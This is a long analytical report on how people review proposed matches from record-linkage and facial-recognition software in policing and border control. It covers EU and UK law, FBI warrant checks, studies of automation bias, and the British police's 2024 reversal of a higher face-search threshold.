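The chapter on the detector does not require a second reviewer or a written reason, and it sets no standard of proof for deciding that two files describe one person. In June 2026 the European Commission was still promising that a handbook would explain how to verify yellow links.

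### Fewer checks and one-year logs

The Commission wants people to check as few links as is safe. The 2023 regulation states that "it is necessary to limit the number" of yellow links because of the burden on travellers and officials. If reviewers keep turning yellow links white, the Commission can ask eu-LISA to adjust the matching program, within the similarity rules. This is a reasonable way to save work if the reviewers are right, but if they tend to approve whatever looks plausible, the adjusted program would repeat their mistakes in links that no one checks.

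The logs could help an auditor to detect this. For each comparison, the identity repository records which details counted as the same or similar, the colour that the program chose, the colour after any manual check, and later changes. An auditor could work out how often reviewers turned yellow links red, or how often someone corrected a white link. The rules do not require the logs to include the reviewer's reasons or the documents they looked at. The repository also has to delete the logs within a year. West Midlands Police kept confusing the same two people for more than two years, and by the end of a case that long, the record of the first comparison would be gone.

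The detector deletes a link once either file leaves its database, and border records last three years, according to *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026). Someone who shares a name and birth date with a wanted man and visits Europe every four years might therefore have to prove again on each trip that he is a different person.

A new version of the 2023 regulation, dated 4 March 2026, adds asylum data to the comparison. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/327* (European Commission, 2026) made this change to the twin regulation for borders and visas, updating the lists of data fields but not the similarity rules. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) had reviewed the drafts for both regulations together because they were essentially the same.

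### The AI Act and the second pair of eyes

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is broader and less specific. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should have led them to reject it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

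The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If a similar rule had applied in Britain, Thames Valley Police would have needed two people to confirm Alvi Choudhury's match before arresting him.

The benefit of a second check depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each reviewer misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But if they look at the same two photographs and the same resemblance fools them both, the second check adds very little. The Act's introductory text suggests that recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough, and the second person need not look at any new evidence.

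The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the fields where a wrong match is most likely to lead to arrest or removal.

Software that compares names and birth dates may fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The Act lists certain police uses as high-risk, including profiling during an investigation, but does not name record linkage. Its introductory text gives finding duplicates among applications as an example of a narrow task that can be exempt from the high-risk rules, although the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. Software that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI. This could exclude the detector's test for similar names, but probably not the biometric matching behind it, which eu-LISA says uses AI.

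The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for biometrics, policing and migration until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were late. Under the Act, AI components that enter service in the EU's own large databases before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

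The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's rules for significant decisions that police make by automated means. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on someone or a similarly serious adverse effect. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, a force must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

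If a decision is solely automated, the force must tell the person it affects and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The force can skip those steps for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometrics or ethnicity.

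European data protection regulators gave an older, more demanding explanation of "meaningful" in guidelines they adopted in 2018, while Britain was still in the EU. They called for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, and they rejected review that is only a "token gesture". An analyst who has to clear 200 proposed matches by the end of the day might have the authority but could hardly consider all the data.

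The harder problem for merged records is identifying which decision the test applies to. Suppose software merges the two Steeles automatically, and an officer reads the merged record and arrests the son. The arrest is plainly a significant decision, and a person made it. The merge came earlier and had no legal effect of its own. A force could argue that the officer's involvement was meaningful even though nobody had compared the father with the son. The courts might reject that argument, but the wording of the Act does not rule it out.

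The same Act also made mistakes like this harder to reconstruct. Police must still log when someone consults or discloses a record in an automated system, but they no longer have to log the justification.

### Calling the agency that entered the record

The National Crime Information Center is the FBI's national database of wanted and missing people, stolen property and court orders. When a search produces a hit, the FBI requires the officer's agency to contact the agency that entered the record before making an arrest or seizing property. Under the FBI's operating manual, a hit alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest.

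Confirming a hit means establishing that the person in front of the officer is the person in the record, that the warrant is still outstanding, and that the agency holding the warrant will collect or extradite the person. The agency that entered the record must reply within ten minutes to an urgent request and within an hour to a routine one, so someone has to be available day and night.

This check is more useful than looking at the same screen again, because the other agency can consult its own files. It might have a photograph, a description of a tattoo or fingerprints that never reached the national database. A call like this might have prevented Marc Smith's arrest on Mark Smith's warrant, if the officers had asked for a detail that distinguished the two men. It would help the Steeles less if the agency that entered the warrant had already merged their records, because its file would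 contain the same error.

The timing of a check matters as much as the check itself. In 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether the neighbouring county had a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. The neighbouring county's computer showed one, but when a clerk looked for the paper copy, she found that the court had recalled the warrant five months earlier. She reported the mistake within about 15 minutes, but the officers had not waited for her. They had already arrested Herring, searched him and his truck, and found drugs and a gun. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could still use that evidence.

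### Green's objection

These rules are based on the assumption that a person who checks a machine's output will catch its mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some stressed that officials should keep their discretion, and some required the human's role to be meaningful.

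Green argues that people are often unable to do what these policies require. The research he reviews found that people defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. Training and explanations of the output did not reliably fix this. He also argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than openly having none. An agency can justify adopting an otherwise indefensible tool by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of the people who chose the tool.

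He would require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public could then review the agency's case through a democratic process, which could reject it.

One reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity, giving reasons and taking responsibility. A border guard who listens to a traveller may do some good even if the guard is no better than the program at comparing names. But listening would have done little for A if the guard still believed he was the deportee. The paper also criticises laws that add a human without specifying that person's role, which supports part of Green's case.

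Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues accept that human oversight often fails, and in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) they propose four conditions for it to succeed: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and suitable intentions. The EU's detector meets the first condition because the reviewer chooses the link's final colour. It partly meets the second because the reviewer sees the linked identity data and, at the border, can question the traveller. A guard with a long queue may lack the self-control the third requires by the end of a shift.

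The detector's reviewers also have an advantage over many of the people in the research Green cites. Much of that research concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime, which a reviewer can't look up. Whether two files describe the same person is already a fact, and a reviewer can often find it out with new fingerprints or a phone call. Green's objection is therefore weaker against the FBI's rule, which requires someone to look for more evidence, than against a rule that requires an analyst to look at a match score and click "confirm".

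Green argues that the promise of a human reviewer often helps persuade an agency to use the software. Once the agency has decided to use it, the most common defence of oversight, that an imperfect reviewer is better than none, may be true. But it isn't guaranteed, because a reviewer can turn a correct link into a wrong one. An agency could test its reviewers before relying on them by mixing pairs with known answers into their normal work and counting how many they got right. None of the rules described here expressly requires that test.

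## How well do people judge proposed matches, and does seeing the machine's score change their answer?

To test its reviewers, a force would need pairs of records that it already knew did or did not belong to the same person. Boyd, Guiver and colleagues, in *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy*, created such pairs by generating 495,369 records for 47,337 imaginary people. Each record had a name, sex, date of birth and address, and the researchers added the kinds of error found in real administrative files. A matching program scored the pairs. The researchers then sorted them into 31 batches by score and drew 100 at random from each. Seven reviewers with differing amounts of experience judged the sample.

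The reviewers' estimates were close to the truth overall, but when the score was low, they tended to reject pairs that matched. They said afterwards that these pairs were hard to judge because the records had few fields and many errors.

Mistakes of this kind make a program look better at finding matches than it is. Suppose it joins 900 of 1,000 matching pairs, or 90%. If reviewers recognise only 60 of the 100 it missed, they will count 960 matches and conclude that it found 94%. A police force that relied on such reviewers would underestimate how many merges its software had missed.

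### Agreement between reviewers

Boyd and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more judges that allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two reviewers gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs of records. Pₑ is how often they would agree if they answered at random with the same overall proportions of "match" and "non-match". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

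The seven reviewers had a kappa of 0.601, and the usual rule of thumb counts anything above 0.60 as good agreement. If they called half the pairs matches, two reviewers would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.601 means they actually agreed about 80% of the time. If they called four fifths of the pairs matches, chance agreement would be 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) and actual agreement about 87%. Two reviewers would then disagree on about one pair in five in the first case and one in eight in the second, so whether a person's record is merged with a stranger's may depend on who was on shift.

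Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as these seven were about the low-scoring pairs. Seeing each pair's score may also have caused some of their agreement. The study had no group of reviewers who worked without the scores, so this effect can't be measured.

### When the reviewers supply the truth

Most agencies have real records but no list of the correct matches. To test the software, they usually ask people to judge a sample of record pairs and treat those judgements as the truth, or "gold standard". *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets* describes this process for health, birth and death records in Indiana. For each of four datasets, two trained reviewers judged at least 15,000 pairs, and a third settled any disagreement.

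The first two reviewers disagreed on between 1.8% and 13.6% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The highest rate came from matching a national death register, whose records were largely complete but had fewer fields to compare. One reviewer had a disagreement rate of 59% on that dataset, despite having the same training as everyone else. This person may have been clicking the wrong button or unusually reluctant to call anything a match. If only one reviewer had judged each pair, the problem might have gone unnoticed.

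The researchers then scored a matching program against these judgements, and scored it again after changing the answers to the disputed pairs. The program's scores often changed significantly. On the newborn records, where many babies had placeholder names and shared a birth date, the program scored better when the researchers reversed all of the third reviewer's decisions. Either the third reviewer or the program was often wrong about those babies, but the data could not show which.

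On the other datasets, the program usually did best when measured against the original judgements, and the paper cites this as support for using a third reviewer. The argument would be weak even if the reviewers had been entirely independent of the program, which they were not.

The trainers had used a program based on the Fellegi–Sunter model to help prepare their practice pairs, and the program under test used the same model. Reviewers who learned from those pairs may have picked up some of the model's tendencies.

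*A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review* (Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues, 2022) reports that human reviewers in some studies rejected between 15% and 37% of the links a program had made. This figure has the same problem. Without an independent record of which links were correct, it could mean that the program made many wrong links or that the reviewers were too cautious.

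Police are better placed than hospitals to check independently whether two records belong to the same person, at least for people they have arrested. A force could use fingerprints to establish which pairs of custody records belong to one person, then ask analysts to judge the same pairs with the fingerprints hidden. The test would not cover witnesses and victims, who seldom have fingerprints on file.

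The choice of pairs to review matters too. Lam and colleagues, whose smaller sample roughly doubled the error in the estimated match rate, concentrated review on the records with the most ambiguous candidates. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it made the sample less representative by gender and by which fields agreed. An agency can't treat the error rate among its hardest pairs as the error rate of the whole database. Lam and colleagues also measured sampling error using data with known answers, so real reviewers' mistakes would add to that error.

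### What reviewers go by

In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review* (2026), Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues served as their own reviewers. All six judged every sample of difficult record pairs drawn from a public population database, without knowing which pairs were true matches. Each sample had 100 matches and 100 non-matches, but the samples differed in the variety of their agreement patterns and in which fields the reviewers saw. The choice of fields mattered more than the variety of pairs. The reviewers also seemed to rely on "mental models", their own ideas of what a match looks like.

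An analyst who thinks of a match as "same name, same phone" will accept the father and son, both called Samuel Steele, as one person. On this evidence, showing that analyst an address or a custody photograph should help more than showing them a more varied set of pairs. The disagreement over the Indiana death records also suggests this, since those reviewers had fewer fields to compare.

*Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care* describes a project in Rio de Janeiro that gave its eight reviewers a few general rules. If a name was rare, they were to accept the match even if other details disagreed. If it was common, every other detail had to agree. For names in between, the date of birth had to agree, along with either the address or the mother's name. These rules roughly approximate the weights in a matching program, and they fail in the same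 case. A father and son who share a rare name would count as one man, even if their dates of birth differed.

Software can measure how rare a name is more precisely than people can. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) cites a 1975 study by Newcombe and Smith, which found that a computer working alone could often identify duplicates in good-quality lists of people more accurately than a computer assisted by highly trained clerks. Winkler explains that the program can count how common each name is across the whole list. A shared surname of "Martinez" is strong evidence of a match in Minneapolis but much weaker evidence in Los Angeles. A clerk looking at two records has only a general impression of how common the name is, and may overrule the program on that basis.

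The finding is old and applies to clean lists. With matching software, the 1990 US census needed 200 people for six weeks instead of an estimated 3,000 for three months. The Bureau still needed those 200 because some forms lacked a first name and an age, and someone had to find these in other files or by visiting the address. Much police intelligence is more like those incomplete forms than a clean list.

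Winkler's explanation also supports showing reviewers the match score, because it contains information about rarity that they can't get from the two records. However, reviewers who see the score may agree with it instead of judging the records themselves.

### The order of a candidate list

The best test of this risk on professionals involved fingerprint examiners. When police search a mark from a crime scene against a fingerprint database, the software returns a list of candidate prints with scores, the most similar first. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted altered lists into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study.

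Each examiner received 160 marks, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. Most lists did not contain the matching print, as in real casework. In the others, the researchers put it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The same mark and print appeared in different positions for different examiners, so the prints could not explain a difference in how examiners judged them. The examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match.

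Across 55,200 comparisons, examiners failed to identify the right print 27.4% of the time, either by ruling it out or by calling it inconclusive. The researchers had chosen marks of medium and low quality. Position in the list alone made no significant difference to the failure rate, which was 26.2% when the right print was at the top and 26.3% when it was at the bottom. Examiners spent significantly longer on the right print when it was at the top, and quick comparisons were more likely to be wrong. In quick comparisons, they were also more likely to miss the right print if it was lower down, but position mattered much less when they took their time.

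False identifications were rare, at 49, but clustered in the top two places on the lists. This would partly be expected even without bias, because the software ranks the most similar wrong prints highest. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors happened when the right print was lower on the same list. However, 37 of the 49 came from lists on which the examiner had marked more than one print as a match, probably by misclicking, since no list could contain more than one. After the researchers removed those 37, no false identifications remained in the 20-candidate lists that contained the right print.

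Two further experiments also varied the scores. Stretching the range of scores had no clear overall effect on missed matches in either experiment, so Dror and Wertheim conclude that scores matter less than order. But in the second experiment, shuffling the candidates led to more misses while also roughly halving the average score beside the right print, so either change could have caused the extra misses. In the third, position had no significant effect on misses or viewing time, while examiners spent longer on prints with higher scores. The evidence that order affects examiners therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, and it is stronger for where they direct their attention than for what they conclude.

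An agency could remove the effect by shuffling the list and hiding the scores. Dror and Wertheim do not go as far as recommending this, because a good ranking also helps examiners spend their time well. A less disruptive precaution would be to check how long reviewers spend on candidates near the bottom of the list.

A list of candidates can also mislead people into assuming that it contains the right answer. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a study of Italy's police image recognition system, describes this risk for witnesses who see all the candidates at once. Similarly, an analyst with ten possible Samuel Steeles on the screen may choose the closest match even when none of them is the right person.

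### Being told "same" or "different"

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested a less subtle kind of influence. They recruited 376 members of the public in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged check pairs of celebrity faces. The remaining 343 judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person.

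Some participants saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they were told came from a computer or from another human. In fact, the experimenters assigned the labels so that each pair of faces was labelled "same" for half of the people who saw labels and "different" for the other half.

| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
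|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns separate two things that a label might change. Sensitivity is how well people can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion is how much similarity they demand before they answer "same", with a lower number meaning that they demand less. If H is the share of same-person pairs they accept and F is the share of different-person pairs they accept, then

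d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For pairs labelled "same", z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.25 and a criterion of about 0.05.

The labels clearly shifted the criterion, meaning that people needed less evidence to give an answer when the label agreed with it. Differences in sensitivity, or how well people could tell matching faces from non-matching ones, were small enough to be chance. Ratings shifted by an average of 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale, and by up to a full step around the middle, where people were unsure.

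Suppose reviewers like these faced 1,000 proposed merges, 100 of them false. They would accept 19 of the false merges without a label, and 25 if every pair were labeled "same person". The six additional errors are a direct measure of automation bias. The other 19 would happen even without the label because the task is hard, so removing it would not be enough to make these people good reviewers.

Telling people to discount the machine doesn't seem to work either. Howard's volunteers were more likely to distrust other humans than computers, yet labels from both sources swayed them about equally. In an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, people followed the on-screen labels even though they had been instructed to ignore them.

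The machine's answer influences people more when the evidence is poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that a program's answer swayed people more when the faces were masked. The equivalent for records would be a pair with no address and only a partial date of birth, and such pairs tend to fall in the review band.

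*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that people shifted towards answering "match" when they were shown only the program's "match" or "mismatch" rather than a similarity score. A score can show a reviewer that a case is borderline, but it gives no warning when a false match scores highly, as the two men called Khalid Mehmood did at 0.98.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

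If seeing an answer lowers people's standards, the obvious remedy is to have them decide before they see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain each judged three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of threats and one of trespassing. For each case they read seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and were shown an incorrect assessment, supposedly from an AI system. About half saw the assessment before giving their own judgement, and half saw it afterwards.

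In both this experiment and a second one, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before giving their own answer. The likely reason is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Agudo and colleagues also describe a study by Buçinca and others in which people chose ingredients for a meal. Those who answered before seeing the advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, though they sometimes still did.

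Many real systems work in the riskier order. In Catalonia, a program called RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and officials then confirm or change the rating. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest automation bias but don't establish it, because the 18% applies only to prisoners rated high risk, while the 3.2% covers all ratings, and officials may be right to accept most of the low ones. Measuring automation bias requires cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, which these experiments supply.

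*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) shows how much a machine's answer still influences people who have already given their own. In the study, 129 members of the public judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. For each pair, they gave an answer and said whether it was a guess, probable or definite. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own.

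The advice raised overall accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But on the six pairs that the system got wrong, people became less accurate after seeing its answer. Their accuracy fell by 31% of its starting value when they had ten seconds to look, and by about 45% when they had two or five seconds. The difference between those falls was not statistically significant, but the experiment included only two of the system's wrong answers for each viewing time, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

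People's confidence in their first answer predicted whether they would switch to the system's answer:

| First answer | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

These are shares of all the pairs, including those on which the person already agreed with the system, so they understate how often people switched when they disagreed with it. The two columns are still very similar. People switched when they were unsure of themselves, and they were hardly better at resisting wrong advice than right advice.

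They also could not check the advice, because the photographs were gone by the time it appeared, whereas an analyst who disagrees with the software can reopen both records. Having analysts decide before they see the score also leaves a note of what they first thought. If an analyst's two answers differ, a supervisor can ask what changed the analyst's mind. However, deciding first adds a step to every pair, which a unit with a long queue may not want.

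### From faces and fingerprints to records

In these experiments on influence, only the fingerprint examiners were professionals doing what they believed was real work. The people who judged faces and defendants were volunteers from the public. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that professionals and laypeople respond to such advice in much the same way. Hua and colleagues note that experience of comparing faces at work does not reliably make people better at it, although highly trained facial examiners do outperform novices. Neither point shows how a police analyst would behave.

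Comparing records also differs from comparing faces. People judge a face largely as a whole and often can't explain why two photographs look alike. An analyst comparing records can see that the surnames match but the birth dates don't, and can often look for more evidence. That should make a wrong suggestion easier to resist, provided the analyst takes the time to look.

Other features carry over more directly. Like a fingerprint list, a record search can rank candidates by match score, so analysts could well give less attention to those lower down. A proposed merge resembles Howard's "same person" label, because the software suggests the answer before the analyst opens either record. The colours and symbols that many tools place beside each field may also steer the reviewer. The Indiana software showed agreeing fields in green and disagreeing ones in red, and treated "court" and "ct" as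 a disagreement, so the same address written two ways could appear in red.

None of the record studies described here compared reviewers who could see the score with reviewers who couldn't. Boyd's reviewers all saw it. A police force that tested its analysts with hidden pairs could make that comparison by showing half the analysts the score from the start and the other half only after they had answered. The hidden pairs would need to include some high-scoring false matches, such as a father and son with the same name and phone, because trusting the score does the most damage in those cases.

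## What happens when an agency raises or lowers the threshold?

An agency that changes the threshold changes which candidates reviewers see. Raising it removes wrong suggestions but also some right ones, which reviewers then cannot judge. In 2024, British police raised the threshold for face searches of the Police National Database, found that most searches then returned nothing, and lowered it again a month later. These searches propose identities and do not merge records, but the threshold works in the same way.

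### How a face search works

Suppose a doorbell camera films a burglar. An officer sends a still image to a trained operator, who searches it against about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The software scores each photograph for its similarity to the still and lists the best matches, leaving out any that score below the threshold. If no photograph scores high enough, the list is empty.

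The operator compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer. The officer has to look at it again and find other evidence, such as a fingerprint on the window, before acting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software describes search results as intelligence, not evidence.

A government guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), lets the police choose the threshold, but they must consider their duty to treat everyone fairly when they do.

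### The order and its reversal

In September 2024 police chiefs learned the results of tests that the Home Office had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The facial recognition software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the search photograph showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used National Police Chiefs' Council documents to reconstruct what happened next.

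The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the order the following month.

The public found out more than a year later. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published test results and announced that it had acted on them, and Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal soon afterwards. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator learned of the bias only the week before the Home Office published the results, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

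### Error rates by group and setting

For the tests described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory mixed photographs of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. Most of the volunteers came from acting agencies, and some were teenage police cadets.

It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph it had left out, so any match in the second group was false. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But police don't know whether the person they want is in the database, and without a threshold the software always returns someone.

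The table shows how often the software returned the right person when that person was in the database, and how often it returned at least one wrong person when the right one was not. The groups refer to the person in the search photograph. The people at risk are those in the database whom the software wrongly returns, and they usually belong to the same group as the person in the photograph.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
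|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person returned** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| **Wrong person returned, everyone** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
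| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. The Home Office's summary suggests it was about 0.80 or lower, because it reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting, and the table shows that rate at about 0.80 or below. At those thresholds, at least one in ten photographs of Black women produced a false match.

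Wilding and Boffey report that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from a threshold of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. The laboratory ran roughly 800 of these searches with photographs of white women, so 0.1% is about one false match, and a second would have halved the ratio. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to less than five but widens the gap from about 10 percentage points to 57. The software therefore looks fairer when judged by the ratio, even though it wrongly suggests many more Black women as suspects.

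A very high threshold also affects racial groups unequally, but through missed matches. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. A missed match does not harm the person in the photograph, though it may leave a victim's case without a suspect.

On these figures, 0.85 looks like an easy choice for photographs like the volunteers', which were mostly sharp and well posed. Compared with 0.80, it removed more than nine tenths of the false matches and still found 97.4% of the people who were there. The remaining differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant. Real searches are harder because a still from a shop camera may be blurred or show half a face. The laboratory warns that image quality affects the scores of both right and wrong matches, so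 police might need a different threshold.

The national database is also about 106 times as large as the one in the test, so the software has many more strangers to confuse with the person in the photograph. If every added photograph carried the same small risk, a false match rate of 0.2% would rise to 1 − 0.998^106, or about 19%. This probably overstates the increase, since some faces produce far more false matches than others, but the true rate could still be many times 0.2%.

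The mix of people police search for matters too. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the search photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people under arrest. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of those false candidates.

A threshold reduced the number of false candidates in every group but made this imbalance worse. In 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, the software would rank a Black woman first about 40 times with no threshold and 12 times at a threshold of 0.70, a drop of about 70%. For white men, the number would fall from 470 to 38, a drop of about 92%. These numbers depend on the equal split between groups in the test database, so they would be different in the national one.

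### How many true leads did the police lose?

Police make about 25,000 of these searches a month. If 56% return candidates, operators have 14,000 lists to check, compared with 3,500 if 14% do. The higher threshold would therefore have removed 10,500 lists a month. To know whether this would have harmed investigations, the police would need to know how many of those lists contained the right person.

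Two invented cases show how much the answer could vary. Both start with 14,000 lists and end with 3,500.

| | Lists with the right person, before | Lists with the right person, after | True leads lost | Lists of only wrong people removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong suggestions | 3,000 | 2,800 | 200 | 10,300 |
| Mostly right suggestions | 10,000 | 3,400 | 6,600 | 3,900 |

The forces lost one true lead in 15 if most suggestions were wrong, and operators no longer had to check 10,300 lists that contained no true match. But if most suggestions were right, the forces lost two thirds of their true leads, a greater loss than they described in their complaint.

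To find out which was closer to the truth, the council needed to know how many matches operators confirmed at each threshold, and how many of those later proved correct. It could have run one month's photographs at both thresholds and investigated the candidates that only the lower one returned. Wilding and Boffey report no such figures.

Scottish figures suggest that most lists produced no match or lead. Police Scotland made 3,813 face searches of the national database in the year to March 2024, before the threshold changed. These produced 57 positive matches or leads (1.5%), according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). At that rate, 25,000 searches a month would produce about 370 leads, far fewer than the 3,500 lists that remained under the higher threshold.

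This doesn't prove that the higher threshold was harmless, since some of the 370 might have had low scores. Scotland may also be unusual. The commissioner found that low-quality Scottish custody photographs made the searches less effective, and Police Scotland did not collect data to evaluate how well the searches worked.

### The case for each threshold

The forces had a reasonable argument, because the matches that a higher threshold removes may include the ones police most need. The government's guide describes how police matched camera footage of a man who had attacked a woman to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier. They arrested him within 48 hours, and he is now serving a life sentence. Fourteen years of ageing could easily lower a similarity score, though the guide does not give the score in this case. A Home Office factsheet with the same title, *Police use of facial recognition*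 (2025), describes a man who admitted 79 burglaries after a face search identified him. These are hand-picked successes, but they show that losing one lead could leave serious crimes unsolved.

Wrong suggestions, however, waste officers' time and put innocent people under suspicion. Pete Fussey, who previously reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, made both points to Wilding and Boffey. He also asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", the news site DIGIT reported.

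Alvi Choudhury's arrest for a burglary in Milton Keynes is a known case of harm. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held him for almost ten hours and released him at 2am. He is claiming damages.

The Home Office defends the software by saying that people check every result. Those checks support a low threshold only if the operator and the investigating officer catch the errors. The laboratory did not test whether they do, or whether their checks make the error rates more or less unequal. In the experiments on face comparison, a computer's suggestion made volunteers more willing to accept a match.

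Under the cost rule, police could also set a lower threshold for an attempted murder than for shoplifting, instead of using one national setting.

### Judging the tool by how often it returns something

The forces complained about how few results they were getting, but their complaint doesn't show whether the results had become more accurate. Their focus on quantity is understandable, because an officer notices an empty list at once but can't tell whether the burglar has never been in custody or the threshold has excluded his photograph. An empty list feels like a failed search even when it is correct because police have never arrested him.

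A wrong face, by contrast, can feel like progress until someone checks it. If the check is poor, the officer may never learn that the face was wrong. Officers who judge the software by their own experience will therefore tend to prefer a low threshold, even if most of the extra faces are useless. In Scotland, staff agreed that face searches were useful, although the force had no data on their effectiveness. The staff may have been right, since a few solved murders could justify thousands of fruitless searches.

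### The replacement software

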